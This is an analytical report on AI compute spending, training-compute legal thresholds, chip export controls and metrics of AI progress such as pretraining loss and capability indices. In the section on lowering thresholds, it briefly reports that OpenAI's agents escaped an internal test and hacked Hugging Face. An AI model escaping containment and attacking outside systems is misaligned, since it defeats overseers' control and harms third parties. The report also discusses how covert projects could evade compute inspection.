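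Chinese companies can't spend their whole $75 billion chip budget on Huawei chips, because Huawei doesn't make enough. Its 1.5 million chips for 2026 would cost $30 billion at $20,000 each, leaving $45 billion. If all of that bought Nvidia chips at list price, the American lead would be a little over 7 to 1, in line with most estimates of the two countries' total computing power. But some of the $45 billion will buy less, because smugglers charge more than list price, and some of it, like Tencent's prepayments, is for computing power that may arrive only later.

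Liang's minutes are more favorable to Huawei, describing its 950 SuperPoD as comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell systems in performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint. If that is right, the dollar ratio of about 5 to 1 is a fair guide to what the money would buy once Huawei can fill the orders. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the 950DT's published speed, unless Huawei charges far less than Epoch AI thinks or the comparison is based on memory bandwidth, where the two chips offer about the same per dollar.

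Dollars also become a worse guide to computing power over time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the big cloud companies' capital spending grows about 70% a year, while the computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that installed in 2024. If both rates lasted three years, yearly spending would grow almost fivefold and yearly additions of computing power almost twentyfold. Better chips explain much of the difference, but if performance per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, 70% more spending would buy only 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computing power. The rest may come from companies spending a larger share of their budgets on chips.

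Chip rents don't have to follow the price of new chips. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for capacity. At $2.60 an hour instead of $2, V3's final run would cost $7.2 million for the same computing. OpenAI, which rents nearly all of its hardware, planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. A forecaster who assumed that each dollar buys more computing than in 2025 would overestimate the growth in OpenAI's computing to the extent that it signed new contracts at the higher rents.

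Dollars and computing power also give different impressions of how the gap between the United States and China is changing. Moody's forecast implies that Chinese spending will rise about 2.3-fold in 2026. If American spending rises 70%, the American lead in dollars will shrink from about 7 to 1 to about 5 to 1. But McGuire projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% over the same period, so Chinese buyers will have to spend much of the extra money on foreign chips or wait for Huawei to make more. The dollar gap may also widen again in 2027. Moody's expects Chinese spending to stay at $140 to $165 billion that year, while the American total could approach $1 trillion, which would return the lead to 6 or 7 to 1.

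## Legal thresholds written in operations

Laws that target the most powerful AI models mostly identify them by the number of operations used in training, a measure that depends less on rental prices and accounting than dollars do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the 10²⁶ threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier.

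### Why laws count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of writing legal thresholds in operations. A developer has to plan its chips and time before a run starts, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. A regulator can therefore learn of a powerful model before anyone has trained it, while test scores arrive too late for that. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check the number without seeing the model. Developers also have a reason not to evade the threshold, because using fewer operations with the same methods produces a weaker model.

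Heim and Koessler add that a threshold measured in operations spares small companies, since operations cost money, but how well it does so depends on where it is set. At a third of peak 8-bit speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 19,000 H100s running for 90 days and costs roughly $83 million at $2 per chip-hour. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time takes about 1,900 chips and costs about $8 million, which many startups can afford.

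Heim and Koessler want the threshold to act only as a first filter. It should determine which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results should then determine what precautions the developers take. They accept that a model's abilities, or its effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), would track risk better, but both are much harder to measure. They also expect better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between operations and ability.

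### The current rules

| | Training operations | Condition on the company | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | none | duties since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | signed September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ | same as California | in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | more than 10²⁶ | same as California | signed July 2026 |

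A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. In California, most duties apply only when a model exceeds the operations threshold and its developer also exceeds a revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the operations condition must still publish a high-level transparency report.

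New York reached the same formula by amendment. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the statute the governor signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by their spending on computing, but lawmakers had already agreed to replace that with the revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois went further than the other two states and requires an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

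These thresholds could still change. The European Commission can raise or lower its own, and California's Department of Technology can advise the legislature on which companies to cover. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the design decisions facing California.

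Some bills use dollars instead. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no threshold in operations, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, but its cost by DeepSeek's own figure, $5.576 million, is above Michigan's $5 million threshold. Another estimate implies a rent of $1.16 per chip-hour, at which the same chip-hours would cost $3.2 million and V3 would fall below that threshold.

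The amount of compute a fixed dollar threshold allows also changes over time. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, a $100 million limit allows a run 3.3 times as large after three years. In the short term, the amount can also shrink. When chip rents rose about 30% in early 2026, the price of a 10²⁶-operation run went from about $83 million to $108 million.

The revenue test also has a gap, because it is based on last year's sales. A company that has raised billions from investors but sold little escapes most of California's duties, however large its model. Because the law requires both conditions, a company with high revenue isn't covered if all its models stay under 10²⁶ operations.

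### What counts as an operation

The EU's definition covers operations on floating-point numbers, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes New York's wording as "integer or floating-point operations". Training a model with integer operations would therefore count toward New York's threshold but not, on a literal reading, toward the EU's. This hardly matters yet, since nearly all training uses floating-point numbers.

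Neither definition considers precision. An 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, although older chips can do about twice as many 8-bit multiplications in the same time. On Nvidia's Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. A given model and text require the same number of operations at either precision, but more 8-bit operations fit into the same chip time. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, could therefore be wrong about the total by a factor of 2 to 4.

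Which operations a threshold counts can matter as much. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the known relationship between operations and ability describes pretraining, and because developers fine-tune a model many times, often after someone else has released it. They added that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as many operations as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. That last reason has since weakened. In an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI reported that the compute for reasoning training, which relies on reinforcement learning, had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in about seven months even if it grew tenfold only every five months.

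California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's guidance also counts the operations used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, and laws generally don't count the teacher's training. The table applies each scope to a hypothetical model.

| What the count includes | Total operations | Above 10²⁶? |
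|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Plus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Plus synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | yes |
| Plus training the teacher | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | yes |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope look small but have often obstructed legislation.

Epoch AI sees three problems with thresholds in operations. One is the scope of the count, and another is that operations differ in value. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute, raised the score on a set of hard science questions from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. The same compute spent on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. Epoch AI also cites an early version of DeepSeek's R1, which went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition with reinforcement learning that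 used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Based on DeepSeek's own chip-hours, that share is nearer 4%, which makes the difference in value even larger.

Epoch AI's examples show how much compute an operation count can miss, depending on its scope. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the compute. Microsoft used about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget to generate synthetic data with a stronger model. Developers also use compute to train reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and no current rule counts it.

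The remaining problem is that a model can become more capable after training without any more training operations. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by giving it tools for working on software.

Epoch AI doesn't want to abandon the thresholds, because operations are still auditable and comparable between companies. It thinks regulators could still use a count to identify the models that deserve scrutiny if they add evaluations or rules for whole organizations. This is close to Heim and Koessler's first filter. They disagree mostly on an empirical question, whether the most capable models still exceed the thresholds.

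### How many models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81 (both ranges are 90% intervals). When the forecast was made in April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶.

They assumed the world's total AI computing would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of one forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They assumed each year's largest run would take between 5% and 50% of the training total, and they divided that total among size classes as developers had from 2017 to 2023. They then drew models at random from each size class until its share ran out.

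In that history, a size class with models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute. Since each model in it also used ten times as much, every class held roughly the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year in the top class, which contains everything within a factor of ten of the largest run. This gives a rough shortcut:

new models above a line each year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run ÷ line).

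If the largest run of 2025 was Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest run grows 4.1 times a year, the shortcut gives about 25, 35, 44 and 53 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in the years 2025 to 2028, or 157 in total. Adding the models from before 2025 would bring the total somewhat above the median of 165. The yearly count keeps rising because the threshold is fixed while the largest run keeps growing.

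A threshold set at a tenth of the operations used in the largest training run would keep a regulator's workload steady, at 14 to 16 models a year with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. But developers mostly keep their operation counts secret, so a company couldn't easily tell whether the rule covered it. As the threshold rose, it would also release some models from scrutiny even though they were no less dangerous than before.

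The number of models above 10²⁶ operations looks low so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still referred to "only a handful". That is a law firm's remark, not a careful count, but it fits the conservative scenario best. However, investment has not stalled as it does in that scenario. Developers seem instead to have found better uses for their chips than larger training runs.

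### Frontier models under 10²⁶

Anthropic's disclosure supports this. The company's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that many of the Claude models under 10²⁶ operations used considerably fewer. The article is mainly about limits based on how well a model predicts text. Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and credited much of the recent progress to better training methods, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

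It is easy to see how outsiders came to overestimate Anthropic's training compute. With six operations per token for each active weight, pretraining takes

operations ≈ 6 × (tokens per active weight) × (active weights)².

Nesov had guessed that Claude Opus 4, which ranks below Anthropic's largest models, had 650 billion active weights and trained on 120 tokens per weight, for a total of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, operations grow with the square of the number of weights, so a 30% smaller model takes half as many. Nesov chose the new numbers to fit what Anthropic had said, so they aren't independent evidence.

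A model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU threshold but below the threshold in all three American states. Anthropic would still be a "large frontier developer" in California if it has trained even one model above 10²⁶, and Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably qualify. But duties that apply to a particular frontier model would not cover the smaller one. For example, the first critical safety incident listed in *California SB 53* (2025) concerns access to "the model weights of a frontier model", which would not include the theft of a 7 × 10²⁵ model. A model under 10²⁵ would also fall outside the EU's presumption, although the Commission can designate models on other grounds.

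Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a 10²⁵-FLOP cutoff could burden smaller developers and help the richest ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that the cutoff is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ of leading models. Kaplan's statement undercuts that comparison, since some leading models are within a factor of ten of the proposed line. The worry about small developers is reasonable for a rule without a revenue test, which an $8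 million run would trigger, but much weaker for a rule limited to companies with $500 million in sales.

Lowering the operations threshold wouldn't fix every gap that supporters of the change mention. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that reliance on 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's officials gave another reason. Mission Local reports that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, which depends on the kind of harm, such as injury or dangerously deceptive behavior, and not on the number of operations.

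### Agreements that verify compute

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements to slow AI, many of which would have inspectors monitor only large data centers. The LessWrong user backslashN called it really bad news for such agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms, on the reasoning that everyone with enough chips to use them would be under inspection. If frontier models need fewer operations than the plan assumes, more unmonitored groups could use the published methods. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and a pause could not last as long.

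Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the training methods of 2026 cut that to a third, a covert project would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 39,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision and a third of peak speed. With their servers, these chips draw about 50 MW, and inspectors could plausibly find a site that large. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,900 chips and 5 MW over the same period, or about 950 chips if it takes a year. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100 equivalents, would be enough for more than seventy 90-day runs of 10²⁵ operations at once. An agreement could therefore probably enforce a limit near 10²⁶ for now, but a limit near 10²⁵ would need much more intrusive inspection.

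Negotiators could also limit all of a company's research computing, including the many experiments before a final run, which a cap on single runs would leave untouched. Tadepalli (2026) argues for this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The evaluator METR had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers speed up also has reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so halving research compute would slow progress by about 27%, and a tenfold cut would slow it by almost two-thirds.

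To verify such a limit, inspectors would need to know what a company uses its chips for, which they can't see from outside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute and that outside evaluators check the figures.

### Limits on chips

American export controls apply the same idea to hardware. The Commerce Department's first rule, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links in the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek later trained V3. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on links and relied on arithmetic speed:

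total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation mostly removes the precision problem that the training laws leave open. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 148 trillion 16-bit ones. Both give 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which restrictions began for a chip of its size.

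| | H20 | H100 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 1.2 |

The H100 is almost 7 times as powerful as the H20 in the unit the rule used, but the H20 has 1.2 times the H100's memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.5 million H20s converts to only 224,000 H100e, but that many H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. The rule limited China's ability to train models, though it did much less to limit how many users China could serve or how much reinforcement learning it could do, since reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate many answers.

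Washington then extended its export controls to memory in stages. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself, but the H20 stayed on sale because its memory was already part of a permitted chip. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By August the government had reversed itself and agreed to license the H20.

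A January 2026 Commerce Department rule added memory bandwidth to the policy for faster chips. It offered case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a performance of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second. The B300, with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, would not qualify even if Nvidia slowed its processor as much as it had slowed the H20's.

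## The speed of AI progress and the size of a lag, in loss, scores and months

Limits on operation counts and chips regulate what goes into a model. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, and published its own measurements to support the idea. By that measure, OpenAI's progress became about seven times faster in February 2026, but the pace hardly changed that month on an index of test scores.

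### What each scale measures

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of its training:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 and then 1/4, its loss over the two tokens is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2, or 1.04. Perfect prediction would give zero.

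Loss has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful. With the same tokenizer, a model with a loss of 0.5 can compress a text into half the space that a model with a loss of 1 needs. But there is no known rule for converting loss into ability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 may improve ability more or less than a fall from 0.8 to 0.7.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from test results. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, go out of date quickly, so two models released years apart have often taken none of the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described how to link them:

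expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. Two models with no benchmark in common still end up on one scale, as long as other models connect them.

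The data can't fix the scale's zero or the size of its unit. For example, adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one common-sense test to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 is 46% higher on the older scale and 15% higher on the newer one, but neither percentage is meaningful. Differences can be compared with each other only if the same S-shaped curve fits every benchmark.

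*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic got these reference points wrong in one release, giving the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original from June. Epoch AI scores the October version at 134. If GPT-5 had stayed at 150, the mistake would have increased a 16-point difference to 20 and made all progress look about 27% faster.

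METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Doubling the horizon doesn't make a model twice as capable. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with capability. By their fit, each point on Epoch AI's capability index, in its current units, multiplies the horizon by about 1.17. Steady gains on the index therefore mean exponential growth in hours. A gain of 14 points in a year makes the horizon nearly nine times as long.

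| Scale | What a difference means | What a ratio means |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | information saved per token | relative size of the compressed text |
| ECI | comparable with other differences, if the curve fits | nothing |
| Time horizon | extra hours of work | how many times as long the tasks are |

Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. METR's test suite has very few tasks longer than 16 hours, so it can't reliably measure the best models' 50% horizon, although it should still cover their 80% horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR now has its own capability index, the MCI.

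An hour of benchmark work may also be easier than an hour of real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from index scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues' fit implied in 2025, a factor of 33 delays any milestone by about 21 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the real delay would be longer.

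### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models the company has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same unseen text from its own code, before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so the loss is the number to track. He acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

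overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, where the probability would be about 50%.

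Two days later, METR's analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI reduced its loss more in the nine months after the break than in the four years before it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

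The early, flat part of the curve is open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have had a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would hide two years of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. But Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the curve, and a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026.

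The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gave a less dramatic explanation for the break in the curve. By most accounts OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the break reflects delayed gains arriving together, and gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the data should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating and will keep accelerating.

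The two readings give very different dates for Pachocki's next window. At the recent pace, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months. But if the recent fall includes work that OpenAI should have finished earlier, the average since 2022, about 0.043 a year, is a better guide, and the same fall takes about 17 months. OpenAI may already be closer to the window than these estimates assume, because it has an unreleased model with a lower loss than its public ones.

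### Test scores without a break

OpenAI's progress looks steadier on Epoch AI's index than it does in loss. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Over the same period, the index score for OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153. Loss then began to fall quickly, while the index kept rising at about the same rate. A straight line fitted to the scores of models released up to June 2026 predicted about 166 for early October, and GPT-6 Astra, which was on sale by then, scored 166.

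The speed-up appears in 2026 when measured by loss and in 2024 when measured by the index. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, explains part of the difference. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and compared some models on both scales. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on the index. (Epoch AI's more recent estimates are 130, 134 and 142.) GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but Epoch AI scores GPT-4.5 at 138 and o3 at 147.

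Kaplan concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki's data also supports this, since OpenAI's models gained 27 index points while their loss hardly changed. Pachocki writes that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's loss. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning.

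Reinforcement learning doesn't explain why progress on the index didn't speed up in 2026, when progress in loss did. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from a METR research note of 5 December, in which METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long chains of reasoning. Using tokens better could raise test scores while the loss stays the same, because the ECI and the MCI both let models write as much as they need. If so, OpenAI's models would have improved mainly in their use of tokens until 2025 and mainly in loss during 2026, at a fairly steady overall rate.

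METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less than its full reports. One could test it by giving every model the same small number of output tokens and seeing whether scores then follow the loss. WeirdML comes closest to this among the tests that Epoch AI has studied. It is a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration in 2024, when the index did, which is at least consistent with METR's hypothesis.

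Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's data and hoped that other companies would publish their losses too, which Anthropic did on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though this is less clear than for OpenAI. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so METR compares only the shapes of the curves.

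### Loss per token and common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

A limit on loss per token would treat companies unequally, because their tokens differ in size. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Each token carries less information and is easier to predict, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. Its models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit even if they predicted the text no better.

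In a hypothetical case, two companies test their models on the same 1,000-word text.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Loss over the whole text | 1,040 | 1,260 |

B has the lower loss per token, but A predicts the text better. A common limit of 0.7 per token would stop B now and let A continue. With A's tokenizer, B's total loss of 1,260 would be 0.97 per token, which is close to the figure for GPT-3.5. So the limit would hold B at a level that A could pass with a very old model.

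Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would fix this. In response to the criticism, several OpenAI researchers said that the adjustment is not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. But the companies would also need to test on the same text, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code. If OpenAI shared that code, other companies could train on it, and their losses on it would no longer mean much. An outside evaluator could hold the text, but would need access to every company's models before their later training.

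Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the proposal than tokenizers. Anthropic gained about 10 index points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with almost no change in loss. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is nearly nine months of progress, and a limit on loss would not have slowed it. Zach Stein-Perlman made this objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post and added that a company could easily raise its loss on purpose while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

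### When progress sped up, and by how much

Most of the evidence for a speed-up in 2024 comes from the index and the time horizon, but the two measures give different dates and sizes for it.

| Measure | Start of the faster trend | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score so far | April 2024 | 90% faster |
| Time horizon | October 2024 | 40% faster |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | about 7 times as fast |
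| WeirdML | none found | none |

Epoch AI published the first two rows together and judged them consistent because both speed-ups roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. The 40% speed-up is in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would now double every five. One speed-up is more than twice the other, even though the index and the logarithm of the horizon usually rise together.

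The size of the speed-up also depends on how the analyst splits the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on each of four measures. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted later results best. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, a 2.3-fold difference. If an analyst instead fits a single trend with one bend, the one-time jump probably pulls the bend earlier. That would explain why the index's bend falls in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

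The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. WeirdML did not show a speedup, but it has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

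An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still running in late 2026, separated the index by company. The 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled. Anthropic showed no such change that year, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI set the industry's best scores after its break, so its trend nearly matched the industry's. Anthropic later set the best scores. Each company sped up only once, so someone who saw both breaks in the news and multiplied them would wrongly conclude that the industry had become four times as fast.

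Epoch AI's scores support this account of Anthropic. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's best score rose about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose about 22 points a year.

The two companies' breaks matter because people explain them differently. Many credit the 2024 break to reinforcement learning and the 2025 break to AI systems that help write the code for their successors. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break also came from reinforcement learning, only later. That would make it a one-time gain, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep increasing the pace. Anthropic's loss curve is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since reinforcement learning barely affects loss and Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026.

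Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's published graph in several ways. The graph shows scores on Anthropic's version of the index rising 29 points a year, but dprkay suspects that part of the rise was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration. With only a few models on a graph, a jump can be hard to distinguish from a steeper slope.

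### Turning a gap in scores into months

A lag in months comes from dividing a gap in scores by the pace of progress:

months behind = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on the index, 5.2 points below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time. At the pace of reasoning models, 14 points a year, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind. The same gap would be more than 10 months at the earlier pace of 6 points a year, and about 2 months at 29 points a year.

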